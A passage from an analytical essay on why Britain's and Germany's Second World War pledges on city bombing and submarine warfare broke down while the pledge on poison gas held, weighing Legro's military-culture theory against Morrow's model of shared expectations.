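On 10 May 1940 Britain announced that it reserved the right to respond if Germany bombed civilians in Britain, in France or in any country Britain was helping. This was broader than the position it had acted on in September 1939, when it did not retaliate for the bombing of Poland. That night, according to Hoch, nine British bombers attacked supply lines near the German towns of Geldern, Kleve and Wesel.

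The next night's raid on Mönchengladbach is often called the first on a German city. Legro describes it as possibly accidental and mentions a suggestion that Bomber Command acted without cabinet approval. The evidence for that suggestion is weak, because ministers were discussing such raids every day and showed little irritation on 15 May when the air minister told them about a second attack on the town. The crews were aiming at roads and railways in military use, which even the secret instructions of September allowed. But the same instructions forbade bombing a populated area in the hope of hitting something in it, and the crews were more or less doing that, since they were bombing at night with the navigation of 1940. The raid was therefore doubtful by Britain's own standard, although Germany had no way of knowing that standard.

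Rotterdam was the contested case on the German side. Dutch troops held the north bank of the river, and a German general had demanded the city's surrender. Talks were under way when the bombers arrived. German soldiers fired red flares to call off the attack, and one formation turned back, but the other bombed the old city. The fires left about 80,000 people homeless. Germany could argue that Rotterdam was a defended city in the path of its army and that the timing was an accident. But the bombers had orders to destroy a large part of the city centre to force a surrender, and the failed recall explains only why they bombed during the talks. In the following weeks, Allied reports put the dead at 30,000, more than thirty times the usual modern figure.

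Roosevelt tried to protect another capital, Brussels, that month. In a message sent through Hull, he passed on Belgian assurances that the city was unfortified and held no troops except for police duties, and he reminded Hitler of the order of September 1939. He was trying to turn the vague pledge into a clear rule for one named city, with a claim about troops that neutral diplomats there could check.

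On 15 May the British cabinet authorised bombing east of the Rhine, and that night Bomber Command sent 99 aircraft to the Ruhr. The decision came one day after the bombing of Rotterdam, but ministers had been debating the raids before then, and the air force had been pressing for them since the invasion began. The timing alone therefore does not show that a German breach led Britain to abandon its restraint. Arnold quotes the historian Richard Overy's judgment that the reason was the critical state of the Battle of France, not German air raids.

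Churchill's change of view also supports Overy. On 7 May, Legro notes, Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Britain weaker in the air. By 15 May he was prime minister, the French front was breaking, and the German air force was fully engaged in supporting its army. Keeping the pledge had protected Britain and France while Germany's bombers were idle, but it gave the Allies much less once those bombers were being used against the French army.

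Germany did not retaliate, although its leaders knew about the raids from SS security service reports and its own pledge now allowed it to reply. One of Hitler's staff officers recalled that Hitler attributed the early attacks to someone panicking under the strain of the battle, or to the British air force acting on its own. In the models, a generous interpretation like this is the best response to a possible accident. In Britain's case the interpretation was wrong and, as the models predict, Britain lost nothing by continuing. It bombed Germany throughout June, July and August. British intelligence officers reported large effects on German morale, but Legro attributes their reports more to wishful thinking than to evidence.

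### London, Berlin and the Blitz

By August 1940 both sides were bombing targets in each other's towns. The only limit left was an unwritten one against deliberately bombing the other's capital, which neither side had yet done. Hitler had reserved for himself any decision to launch terror raids in reprisal. But German attacks on British airfields, ports and factories killed more than 250 civilians in July. On 15 August German aircraft mistook the airport at Croydon, on London's southern edge, for a nearby fighter base and killed more than 60 people. Britain did not retaliate by bombing Berlin.

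Nine days later about twelve bombers overshot their targets at Rochester and Thameshaven, some twenty miles east of London, and bombed the city itself. Legro counts four deaths, while other accounts give nine. Hitler was enraged that the crews had disregarded his orders, and they were sent to the infantry as punishment. Lemp, by contrast, had received only a minimal rebuke for sinking the *Athenia*. The crews' punishment might have persuaded the British that the raid was a mistake, but it happened inside the German air force, where they could not see it.

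Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and the bombers left for Berlin that night. Legro writes that some 100 were dispatched, but that is close to Bomber Command's total for the night, and fewer bombed Berlin. Thick cloud covered the city, many of the bombs fell on farmland, and two people suffered slight injuries. The British came back several times, and a raid on the night of 28 August killed about ten people.

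Legro thinks there was good reason at the time to suspect an accident. Germany would not have chosen to open an attack on its main enemy's capital with a dozen aircraft doing light damage, and Churchill himself had earlier played down raids by noting how few people each one affected. Some doubt remains, because a small raid can also be a test of the other side's reaction. But four or nine deaths did not require an answer within a day, so Britain had time to ask Berlin through the Swiss, who were already carrying messages between the two governments.

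On 4 September Hitler promised a Berlin crowd that he would erase British cities. Three days later the German air force attacked London in daylight with about 350 bombers and more than 600 fighters, and it returned every night until early November. Germany presented the attacks as a reply to the raids on Berlin. It also hoped that attacking the capital would force the last British fighters into battle before an invasion. According to Arnold, Goebbels told officials and journalists on the day the attack began that the destruction of London would have to be justified to the world somehow.

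The German high command later undermined its own account. According to Hoch, a communiqué of January 1941 gave 8 August 1940 as the date Germany began to retaliate, more than two weeks before the first British bombs fell on Berlin.

### Why Britain bombed

Historians have offered several explanations of Britain's part in this escalation, and not all of them concern the same decision. Strategy is the strongest explanation for the decision in May. It is stronger still for July, because by then France had surrendered and the British army had left most of its heavy equipment on the beaches at Dunkirk. Churchill wrote in July that he saw no way through without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. Legro adds that the Royal Air Force had believed in such attacks since the First World War and had prepared for little else, so it largely determined Churchill's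 options.

Strategy explains the bombing of Berlin much less well. The city lay near the limit of the bombers' range, so they could carry few bombs there, and some sent on 25 August ran out of fuel on the way home. Revenge fits the timing better. The official British history of the bombing, which Legro quotes, attributes the raid to Churchill's wish that "the Germans get as good as they were giving". But Britain had already been bombing Germany for more than three months, so revenge can explain the choice of Berlin but not the campaign.

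The political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill may have bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into attacking London instead of British airfields, because the airfield attacks were wearing down Britain's fighter defences. That is roughly what happened, and the change of target relieved the airfields. Legro finds little direct evidence of such a plan, and he cites an objection by Frederick Sallagar of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that Britain's fighter force was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August. Its worst period came about two weeks later, so Churchill would have had to foresee the crisis and count on Hitler responding by easing the pressure on the airfields.

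Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, explains the escalation as a series of responses to immediate problems, with effects that leaders on both sides often neither planned nor foresaw. His account fits August better than May. On 15 May the British cabinet deliberately started a bombing campaign against Germany. In August a navigation error gave Churchill an occasion to attack Berlin, and neither he nor Hitler seems to have expected that London would be under attack every night within two weeks. If the twelve bombers had found Thameshaven, Britain would still have been bombing the Ruhr. The limit on attacking capitals might have lasted longer, though probably not much longer, since Britain wanted to bomb Germany harder and no longer treated German restraint as a reason not to.

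## The first-use reservation and poison gas, 1925 to 1945

By the autumn of 1940 Britain and Germany were bombing each other's capitals with high explosive. Both also had gas bombs, but neither used them then or later in the war.

### A ban that became a promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of gas and bacteriological weapons but not their manufacture or storage. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) describes how delegates to the League of Nations had struggled with the fact that many war gases also had commercial uses. One French delegate argued in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. An earlier ban, drawn up at Washington in 1922, never came into force because France would not ratify the submarine rules in the same treaty.

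The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders reads this as a contract, under which a party owes nothing to outsiders and may retaliate with gas if attacked with it. Many governments stated this explicitly in first-use reservations. Britain attached two in 1930, which are printed in Hansard (1955). The first said that Britain was bound only toward states that had joined the Protocol. The second said that it ceased to be bound toward any enemy whose armed forces, "or the armed forces of whose allies", did not respect the ban. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a reference page from an American non-profit, concludes that the reservations and the contractual wording made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement.

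The reservation's reference to allies made the conditions for using gas very broad. Read literally, it would have let Britain gas German cities in 1942 because Japan, Germany's ally, was using gas in China.

Germany had ratified the Protocol in 1929 without a reservation, but its note of September 1939, as Hansard prints it, had the same effect as one by reserving "full liberty of action" if the enemy broke the Protocol. The naval escalator clause had allowed only a proportionate reply, but under the German note a single gas shell could have freed Germany to use any amount of gas, and germ weapons too. The Allied release was looser still, because the joint declaration that the UK Government sent to Washington covered gas as well as bombing and submarines. On paper, the sinking of the *Athenia* could therefore have ended the gas pledge. In practice both sides treated gas separately, even after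 the other two pledges had collapsed.

The United States had signed the Protocol, but the Senate had not approved it when the war began. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* attributes this to a campaign by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups. Japan had not ratified it either.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined on 18 September 1935, about two weeks before Italy invaded it, so the Protocol bound both countries. Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Italy defended this as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Italy's use of gas released Ethiopia from its own pledge, but Ethiopia had no gas and almost no aircraft, so it could not retaliate in kind.

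Japan had been secretly making poison gas since 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. According to a history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the army commander in southern China use gas, but the army chief of staff expressly prohibited its use in July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. He presumably did so because Western powers, unlike China, could retaliate with gas. The Geneva Protocol cannot explain the difference, since Japan had not ratified it.

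In June 1942 Roosevelt tried to extend American protection to China by warning that the United States would treat Japanese gas attacks there as attacks on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". Reports of gas attacks kept arriving, but he did not retaliate. According to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), he and his advisers correctly saw the attacks as the work of local commanders. The 1940 approval makes that doubtful, at least as an account of where the policy came from.

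Legro found that in July 1942 the British army also had reports leaving little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but thought it best to ignore them because retaliation might bring gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Earlier, in late 1940, the War Office had heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia again. It rejected a proposal to threaten retaliation, fearing that an empty threat would reveal British weakness to Germany, and decided that if the Italians did use gas, nobody should publicise it.

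Germany murdered more than two million Jews in its extermination camps, most of them with gas, but the Allies did not treat this as a trigger for their pledges to retaliate with gas. The Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a US campaign group, argued that the pledges justified threatening such retaliation, according to the Museum of Tolerance's *Pressing at the Limits*. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the matter was outside their responsibility.

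### Mustard gas at the Jaslo bridge

The first alarm over the European pledge came on 3 September 1939, when the Polish foreign ministry alleged that German aircraft had dropped mustard gas on civilians, according to *Women, Children Bombed, Warsaw Alleges* in Papers Past. Britain and France did not act on the claim.

Five days later German engineers went to repair a damaged bridge at Jaslo, in southern Poland, where Polish troops had left a mine wired to barrels of oil. Germany said the mine contained mustard gas, which killed the first man to move a barrel. The Evening Post's *Allegation Against Poles* (1939) gives the German embassy's count of two dead and twelve injured, and later reports put the dead at four.

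According to Legro, the German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the use of gas. The assumption was right, though Legro attributes it more to hope than to analysis. General Hermann Ochsner, who ran German chemical warfare, later called the finding a great relief. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, objected when the foreign ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda.

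Newspapers of the time show that Halder did not keep the incident quiet. Papers Past's *The Poles & Gas Warfare* describes how Germany took neutral reporters to see the injured men in hospital. By October Germany was claiming that Britain had supplied the gas, which the War Office denies in Evening Post's *No Gas Supplied to Poland* (1939). The official German statement of 17 September accused the Poles but also promised that German forces would keep to humane warfare. Germany publicised the breach but did not treat it as a release from its own pledge. It was winning quickly, and gas would have slowed its advance.

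German commanders made a similar choice in the summer of 1941, after the invasion of the Soviet Union. They received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. According to Legro, they concluded that there was too little objective evidence, although a single gas bomb might have fallen. The Soviets had captured a German manual on the offensive use of gas and announced that an attack was coming. The official German news agency answered that the manual was for training, which the Protocol allowed.

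### Churchill's promise to Stalin

In March 1942 the Soviet ambassador told Churchill of signs that Germany might use gas in its spring offensive. The online edition of Stalin's *Correspondence with Winston S. Churchill and Clement R. Attlee* (2010) includes the messages that followed. Churchill promised to treat gas used against Russia "exactly as if it was directed against ourselves" and to bomb western Germany with gas "from the moment" of such an attack. Stalin asked for the threat to cover Finland too, and Churchill agreed, though he could not see how Britain would reach Finland. Churchill also offered a thousand tons of mustard gas, but Stalin asked for decontaminating chemicals instead.

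Churchill told Stalin that he had consulted the chiefs of staff. Legro writes that the promise threw them into a frenzy, and that they feared it might lead to immediate gas warfare. Many were especially upset that Britain had no way to check a Soviet claim. A frightened Soviet general, or a calculating Stalin, could in theory have started a gas war over London. In a British staff paper reproduced by History Commons, planners assumed that gas warfare would begin in May 1942 and asked what scale of attack the Axis could mount on Britain, the Middle East, India and Burma.

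The public version was more careful. In his broadcast of 10 May, printed in von Hippel (2022), Churchill said Britain would retaliate for "unprovoked" use, and only "if we are satisfied" that Hitler had ordered it. This wording let the British government again decide whether the conditions had been met. Phillips (2022) writes in *Eighty years ago the British risk compromising Ultra intelligence* that an ambiguous intercepted German message prompted the broadcast, although Churchill had already agreed in April to give a public warning.

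The qualification mattered within days. By 15 May, New Zealand Herald's *Gas in Warfare* (1942) was discussing reports of gas in the Crimea, and according to Time the Red Army accused the Germans of using it at Kerch, which Berlin denied. Britain did not retaliate. Meanwhile, after a day's silence, German radio had answered the broadcast by repeating that Germany would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, according to Otago Daily Times' *Gas Warfare* (1943). Churchill's threat had given both sides an occasion to renew the pledge. A telegram in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows that he offered Stalin another warning in April 1943, based on a rumour from Spain.

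### The *John Harvey* and other leaks

The Allies shipped gas to Italy so that they could retaliate quickly. On 28 November 1943 the American freighter *John Harvey* reached the port of Bari with 2,000 mustard bombs. So few people knew about the cargo that the ship had no priority for unloading, and it was still waiting when German bombers attacked on 2 December. The ship caught fire and exploded, and the mustard mixed with oil on the water.

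Health.mil's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015) reports 628 mustard casualties among servicemen and merchant sailors, 69 of whom died within two weeks, but nobody counted the civilian casualties. Doctors who did not know about the gas left men in their soaked clothes. General Dwight Eisenhower ordered censorship, which Roosevelt and the British war cabinet approved, and Churchill insisted on secrecy because he expected Germany to exploit the disaster. The secrecy probably caused deaths, since people who did not know they had been exposed did not seek the right treatment. When the story leaked, the Combined Chiefs of Staff prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that the Allies would not use gas first.

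At Anzio, south of Rome, in early 1944, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas that drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander immediately told his German counterpart that the release was accidental, and the German believed him. Legro's source is the recollection of a British propaganda official, so the evidence is weaker than for Bari. If the story is accurate, it is the clearest case of a commander preventing a false alarm by explaining himself to the enemy.

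In the last weeks of the war, a leak at a German depot contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around. The German military feared that the Allies would use it as a pretext and recommended telling them where the gas stocks were. Hitler refused, but the Allies did not react.

The two sides also never settled exactly what counted as gas. Before the Normandy landings, British chiefs worried that Eisenhower's plan to use white phosphorus directly against troops, not only for smoke or starting fires, would break the Protocol and provoke a German gas attack. Eisenhower went ahead, according to American Heritage, and Germany did not treat it as a breach.

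### Proposals to use gas first

The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* describes Churchill's readiness to use gas first after Dunkirk, when Britain expected an invasion. He returned to the idea in July 1944, as German V-1 flying bombs fell on London. Churchill wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. They answered that it would take bombers away from more effective raids, would probably not be decisive, and would invite retaliation on England and perhaps on Allied prisoners. Churchill gave way, though he remained unconvinced.

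In December 1943, after heavy losses at the Pacific island of Tarawa, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japan. The Army's planners refused because Germany might then use it against the coming landings in France. Early in 1945 General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wanted to use gas in the invasion of Okinawa. He later said the main obstacle was Britain's fear that a desperate Germany would retaliate with gas.

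Germany's surrender removed that fear. At the end of May, Marshall proposed using mustard gas to "drench" and "sicken" the last Japanese defenders, and General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, supported him. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. The planners also thought they would need the allies' agreement. An Army report discussed disguising the decision with a staged incident but concluded that the truth would soon come out. Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman, and Japan surrendered in August.

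### Why they held back

Fear of retaliation is the best-documented explanation for restraint. It appears in the British reasoning about India, in the American refusal of 1943 and in the chiefs' answer to Churchill. On the German side, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in May 1943 that the Allies could outproduce Germany even in tabun, a nerve agent that Hitler thought only Germany had. Ambros was wrong, since the Allies did not know tabun existed. According to von Hippel, he may have misinterpreted gaps in American journals, which were censoring research on the insecticide DDT. Part of this account comes from a trial in which Ambros was a defendant and had reason to present himself as a restraining influence. But fear of retaliation cannot explain American restraint in mid-1945, by which time the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan only 7,500.

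Many officers doubted that gas was worth using. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, thought high explosive better "hit for hit and pound for pound", and the Royal Air Force did not want gas to displace its bombs. According to Legro, the British and German armies both disliked gas because it hampered movement and brought civilian chemists into military affairs. Yet an American expert concluded after the war that German gas could have delayed the Normandy landings by six months. The services were comparing gas with weapons they preferred, so their doubts do not show that it was useless.

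Unreadiness could explain why gas went unused in Europe in the early years of the war. Legro (2000) notes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that Germany's newest agents were not in deliverable form when war began and that raw materials ran short. Churchill complained bitterly about slow British production. By the end of the war, though, the two sides had stockpiled about half a million tons of gas, five times what armies used in the First World War. Japan had the smallest stock of the major powers and used gas the most.

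The stigma did not stop governments from preparing for gas warfare. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reports that the share of independent states with offensive gas programmes was never higher than on the eve of the war. Churchill dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion. The stigma mattered more in Washington, where Roosevelt had condemned gas publicly and repeatedly, so any successor who used gas first would have had to repudiate him. In late 1943, about three quarters of Americans opposed using gas first. By mid-1945 support had risen to nearly 40%, and according to American Heritage, Truman might have yielded if the war had continued into the winter.

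## Rival explanations of why some pledges held

Britain and Germany broke their pledges on submarines and on bombing cities, but kept their pledge on gas. The enemies and the war were the same in all three cases, so the explanation has to be a difference between the weapons or between the forces that would have used them. Legro compares the three cases for that reason.

### Four explanations and what they predict

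The first explanation is the balance of fear. A government holds back when it expects to lose more from the enemy's retaliation than it would gain by using the weapon. Germany had already lost much of its sea trade and had little to fear from British submarines, while Britain lived on imports. If this explanation is right, Britain should have kept the submarine rules and Germany should have felt free to break them. Both sides feared gas, so both should have held back from using it. British ministers thought Germany was much stronger in the air, so Britain should have been more careful than Germany about bombing.

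In the security dilemma, an idea developed by the political scientist Robert Jervis, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so hostility can grow although nobody wants it. In a legend about King Arthur, two suspicious armies were negotiating when a soldier drew his sword to kill a snake, and the others took this for the start of the battle. The risk is greatest where striking first brings an advantage. General Ochsner, the German gas chief, thought gas gave the attacker this advantage, because he could finish preparing and choose the time, place and scale while the defender struggled to stay ready. The security dilemma therefore implies that the gas pledge should have failed first. Legro thinks a first submarine attack or air raid offered no comparable advantage, so the pledges on those should have held.

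A third possibility is that states obey the rules that have the most legal or moral force. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Legro measured that force by how precise a rule was, how long it had survived challenges, and how widely governments accepted it. By these measures, the submarine rule was at least as strong as the ban on gas. It specified what a captain had to do, and its signatories had reaffirmed it in 1936. No treaty covered bombing. If this explanation is right, states should have kept to the limits on submarine warfare and gas but not on bombing.

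Legro's own explanation is the culture of the armed service concerned. A service will tend to break limits on a weapon it prizes and keep limits on one it dislikes.

The table compares the four predictions with what happened between Britain and Germany. The columns for the security dilemma and service culture follow Legro's scoring, and the other two are based on the reasoning above.

| Weapon and country | Balance of fear | Security dilemma | Law and stigma | Service culture | Outcome |
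|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Germany | Break | Hold | Hold | Break | Broke within weeks |
| Submarines, Britain | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Held until April 1940 |
| Bombing, Britain | Hold | Hold | Break | Break | Broke in May 1940 |
| Bombing, Germany | Break | Hold | Break | Hold | Held until September 1940 |
| Gas, Britain | Hold | Break | Hold | Hold | Held |
| Gas, Germany | Hold | Break | Hold | Hold | Held |

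Service culture accounts for all six cases, fear and law for four each, and the security dilemma for two. Fear does not explain bombing, where the side that thought itself weaker escalated first. Law does not explain why German submarines broke the most detailed rule, or why Germany showed restraint in the air, where no treaty applied.

### Legro's theory of military culture

Legro uses "organisational culture" to mean a military service's beliefs and customs about how its members should fight. A service directs its training, spending and intelligence gathering towards the kind of fighting it believes in. When war comes, its favoured method looks better than the alternatives, partly because nobody has paid to develop them. Political leaders then depend on the service's advice, since it has a near monopoly on expertise, its operations are hard for outsiders to understand, and there is little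 time to change plans.

Culture affects which accidents happen. On 10 September 1939 the British submarine *Triton* mistakenly torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*. British submariners expected to attack warships and other submarines, and even their listening gear was designed to detect submarines, whereas German gear was designed to find merchant ships. A week earlier a German captain had mistakenly sunk the liner *Athenia*, so each crew had sunk the kind of vessel it was trained to attack.

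In Legro's account, culture matters more for what happens after an accident. Officers who like a weapon stress the enemy's hostility, welcome the propaganda and point to the advantages of replying in kind. Those who dislike it keep reports of a breach quiet, accept that it was an accident whatever the evidence, reassure the enemy and turn down proposals to exploit the incident. Britain's reply to the stray bombs on London fits the first pattern, and its handling of reports of gas in China fits the second.

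The evidence for these cultures comes largely from before the war. Germany's submarine arm attracted some of the navy's most ambitious officers, and Dönitz trained them to attack trade. They had so little practice in distinguishing targets that they needed written instructions on the prize rules on the eve of war. The Royal Navy believed that battleships ultimately decided combat at sea and that submarines were a tool for weaker powers. It was too confident in its new sonar to test the equipment critically.

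In air warfare, the two countries' positions were reversed. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, estimated that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, kept on officers who agreed, and founded colleges that taught the doctrine. The German air force's plans ranked destroying enemy air power first, supporting the army and navy second, and anything like strategic bombing last. It required even its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at bombing distant cities.

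Neither the British nor the German army wanted gas. The British army was a loose collection of regiments that looked down on technical officers, and it left gas to its Director of Artillery. The German army planned to win by rapid encirclement, and gas equipment would have clogged its supply lines. Using gas in an attack also required central control, while German practice left decisions to commanders on the spot. When Hugh Dowding, the former head of Britain's Fighter Command, proposed dropping mustard gas on Germany in a draft article of 1942, the chiefs of staff had him delete the proposal.

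The 1994 article deals with accidents and unintended escalation. Legro's book *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) extends the argument to deliberate choices, and *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 1996) applies it to game theory. Models of cooperation usually start with fixed payoffs and predict what rational governments will do. Legro argues that a military service's culture helps to set those payoffs, so an analyst has to explain what each government wants before working out how it will act. The article treats wartime decisions on force as a hard test of this argument, because outside pressure should count most when a country is fighting to survive.

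### Where the theory is weak

Legro compares culture with three rival explanations in seven cases, including the *Oxley* and the encounter between the *Salmon* and the *Bremen*. Culture matches all seven outcomes. The view that all armed services push for escalation, because they want freedom of action and prefer to attack, matches three. The security dilemma and Carl von Clausewitz's idea that accidents in war are random each match two.

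Seven coin tosses would match all seven outcomes only about once in 128 tries. But Legro knew the outcomes in advance, and the seven cases are not all independent tests. Gas counts as two of the seven, although each side's restraint depended partly on the other's. The sinking of the *Oxley* broke no pledge, because the rules did not protect submarines.

The scoring also treats the rival explanations harshly. Legro says that German submarines ran no risk by holding fire and identifying their targets, but he concedes in a footnote that following the rules made them more vulnerable. The spiral of British precautions and German orders was also a security dilemma almost by definition. The table omits the balance of fear, the explanation that fits the gas case best, on the ground that deliberate calculation cannot explain unintended escalation.

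Another difficulty is circularity. Morrow complains that scholars often infer norms from what states do and then use them to explain the same conduct. Legro mostly avoids this by relying on doctrine, planning papers and exercises. But most services hold more than one set of beliefs, and the scholar has to decide which one dominates. The German navy had a strong battleship tradition as well as its submarine arm. The historian Williamson Murray argues that the German air force did emphasise strategic bombing, while Legro regards its believers as a minority. Legro also concedes that the Royal Air Force's thinking was more compatible with gas than the army's, and explains its restraint by its wish to keep its bomb loads for high explosive. The same theory could also have explained a decision by the Royal Air Force to drop gas on Germany.

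Legro has a good answer to the related objection that culture merely reflects a country's position, and that Britain belittled submarines because it was an island dependent on sea trade. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected to fight Japan, which was also an island dependent on shipping. It could not afford enough battleships for that war, yet it did not seriously consider blockading Japan with cheaper submarines.

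The crisis of 1940 is harder to explain by culture. Legro suggests that without the air force's faith in bombing, Churchill might have shared Hitler's reluctance to attack cities. Yet Churchill had opposed such bombing until the French front began to break in May, and the air force's beliefs had not changed. Legro replies that Britain could have used its bombers against German invasion preparations or in the battle at sea. The air force's culture explains why long-range bombing was the option at hand, but Churchill took it when he did because of the crisis. At sea, too, the invasion of Norway ended British restraint, although the navy still had a low opinion of attacks on merchant ships.

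The cultural explanation fits cases beyond Britain and Germany less well. Legro notes that the American navy, like the British, had neglected the submarine between the wars. Yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day of Pearl Harbor. Japanese forces used gas in China but withheld it where Western powers could retaliate. If culture were the main influence, the army should have treated gas the same way against both opponents. Fear of retaliation easily explains the difference.

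The theory also overstates how far an armed service can control what its government says. General Halder could not keep the Jaslo mustard gas out of German propaganda, and the German government blamed the enemy for the bombing of Freiburg, although its air force supposedly had little interest in a war against cities.

Culture is therefore the best available explanation of how Britain and Germany treated ambiguous incidents, but it explains less well the deliberate decisions that ended two of the pledges.

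### Morrow's theory of shared expectations

Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* (2014) offers a different kind of evidence, covering many more wars and proposing a theory of what treaties contribute. Morrow illustrates the role of expectations with two American medics in the Second World War who worked under the same law but had learned to expect different things. One put on his Red Cross bib beside the river Roer in Germany, stood in the open until the enemy had seen him, and fetched a wounded man in a wheelbarrow while all but one of the Germans held their fire. The other served in the Pacific, where he carried a carbine and refused to wear a red cross because he thought it only made him a target.

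In Morrow's model, soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to break a rule. If neither does, both get 0, and if both do, each gets −1. Suppose one soldier dislikes killing prisoners enough that he also gets −1 if he breaks the rule and the enemy keeps it. If he keeps the rule and the enemy breaks it, for instance by pretending to surrender, he gets −3. Breaking the rule therefore gives him −1 whatever the enemy does, while keeping it gives him, on average, −3 times the probability that the enemy breaks it. So he keeps the rule only if he thinks that probability is below one third.

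If both armies consist of such soldiers, either restraint or violation can last, because each soldier's best choice is to follow the pattern everybody expects. Game theorists call the shared belief about which pattern is in force a common conjecture. Before the fighting starts, both armies can learn from a treaty which pattern to expect, though the treaty cannot make soldiers prefer restraint. Morrow adds that treaties help soldiers recognise protected people and places, and give governments principles for situations nobody foresaw.

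Ratification also gives an enemy some information about what to expect. A government that intends to kill prisoners has a reason not to join a treaty protecting them, since its own soldiers might then expect restraint. But governments can lie or change their minds. In 1942 Japan said it would apply the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, which it had not ratified, and then fell far short of doing so. The Allies could not check because the camps were behind Japanese lines.

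Morrow's battle-by-battle model of war also predicts when breaches will come. For example, if breaking a rule raises a side's chance of winning the next battle by ten percentage points and carries a penalty of five units, the side gains by breaking it when winning the battle is worth more than 50 units above losing it. If this is true on the first day of the war, waiting only gives up the advantage. Morrow therefore expects most violations to start early and, when the first one comes late, the winning side to be the more likely offender.

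### Morrow's statistics

Morrow tested these ideas on every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the book, Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, so the United States and Japan form one pair in the Second World War and the United States and Germany another. Morrow then graded how well each side in a pair complied on nine issues: gas and germ weapons, bombing from the air, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, civilians, the wounded, cultural property, armistices and declarations of war.

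Restraint was more likely where both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty. When restraint failed between two such enemies, each was also more likely to answer the other's violations with its own. Both patterns are what one would expect if fear of retaliation enforces the treaties. An earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War* (Morrow 2007), found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but that ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. On that finding, Britain could infer very little about Germany's future conduct from its acceptance of the submarine protocol in 1936.

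Compliance was best on gas and germ weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians, with prisoners of war in between. Morrow attributes this to differences in how many people can break each rule. A government can decide centrally whether to issue gas shells, but any soldier with a rifle can rob or kill a civilian. Lack of opportunity probably explains part of the gap too, since many armies had little or no gas.

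The statistics also confirm that violations tend to come early, according to the publisher's summary of *Order within Anarchy*. The interwar pledges partly fit this pattern. Germany bombed Warsaw on the first day of the war and had given up most of the submarine rules within seven weeks. Britain is an exception, though one case does not refute the tendency. It kept its bombing pledge for eight months and dropped it when it was losing, the reverse of what Morrow expects of a late breach.

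### Objections to the statistics

The most serious objection is selection. If governments ratify the treaties they already mean to keep, ratification will correlate with compliance even if the treaty changes nothing. Morrow largely accepts this, since the theory depends on ratification revealing what governments intend. But selection limits the practical lesson, because persuading a reluctant government to sign would not make it behave like the willing ones. Chilton adds that pressing states to ratify would make ratification less informative.

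The treatment of prisoners of war shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a treaty. Chilton reports that about 100,000 Western prisoners, or 4%, died in German camps, compared with more than three million Soviet prisoners, or 57%. Morrow's theory predicts this difference, because Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. But Germany also regarded its war against the Soviet Union as one of racial conquest, and Soviet ratification probably would not have saved most of those men.

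Coding raises other problems. Someone has to grade each side's conduct from historical records, and the records conflict on the events that matter here, such as whether Rotterdam was a defended city or who first broke the submarine rules. The pairs are also not independent. A war between coalitions of ten states and five yields fifty pairs, while a war between two states yields one, so the two world wars count for a great deal. Chilton also finds the tests hard to follow. The theory chapter lists seven hypotheses, but the results chapter has six questions in its plain version and five in its technical version, and both sets differ somewhat from the hypotheses.

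The findings may also be becoming less relevant. Chilton points out that 196 countries have joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so membership no longer distinguishes countries that intend to comply from those that don't. The data also exclude wars within states, which have become more common than wars between them.

### Features linked to durable pledges

Legro and Morrow agree on less than their shared subject suggests, but both the wartime cases and the wider data support some features of a pledge. One is that the limit should burden both sides about equally. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, takes from the book the point that a state may break a rule if it would gain even when the enemy breaks it too, or if it expects the enemy to gain in that way. Germany stood to gain in that way under the submarine rules, and Britain could see this.

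In the table, "strong" means that evidence from several weapons or enemies supports the same conclusion and that the rival explanations do not easily account for it.

| Feature of the pledge | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
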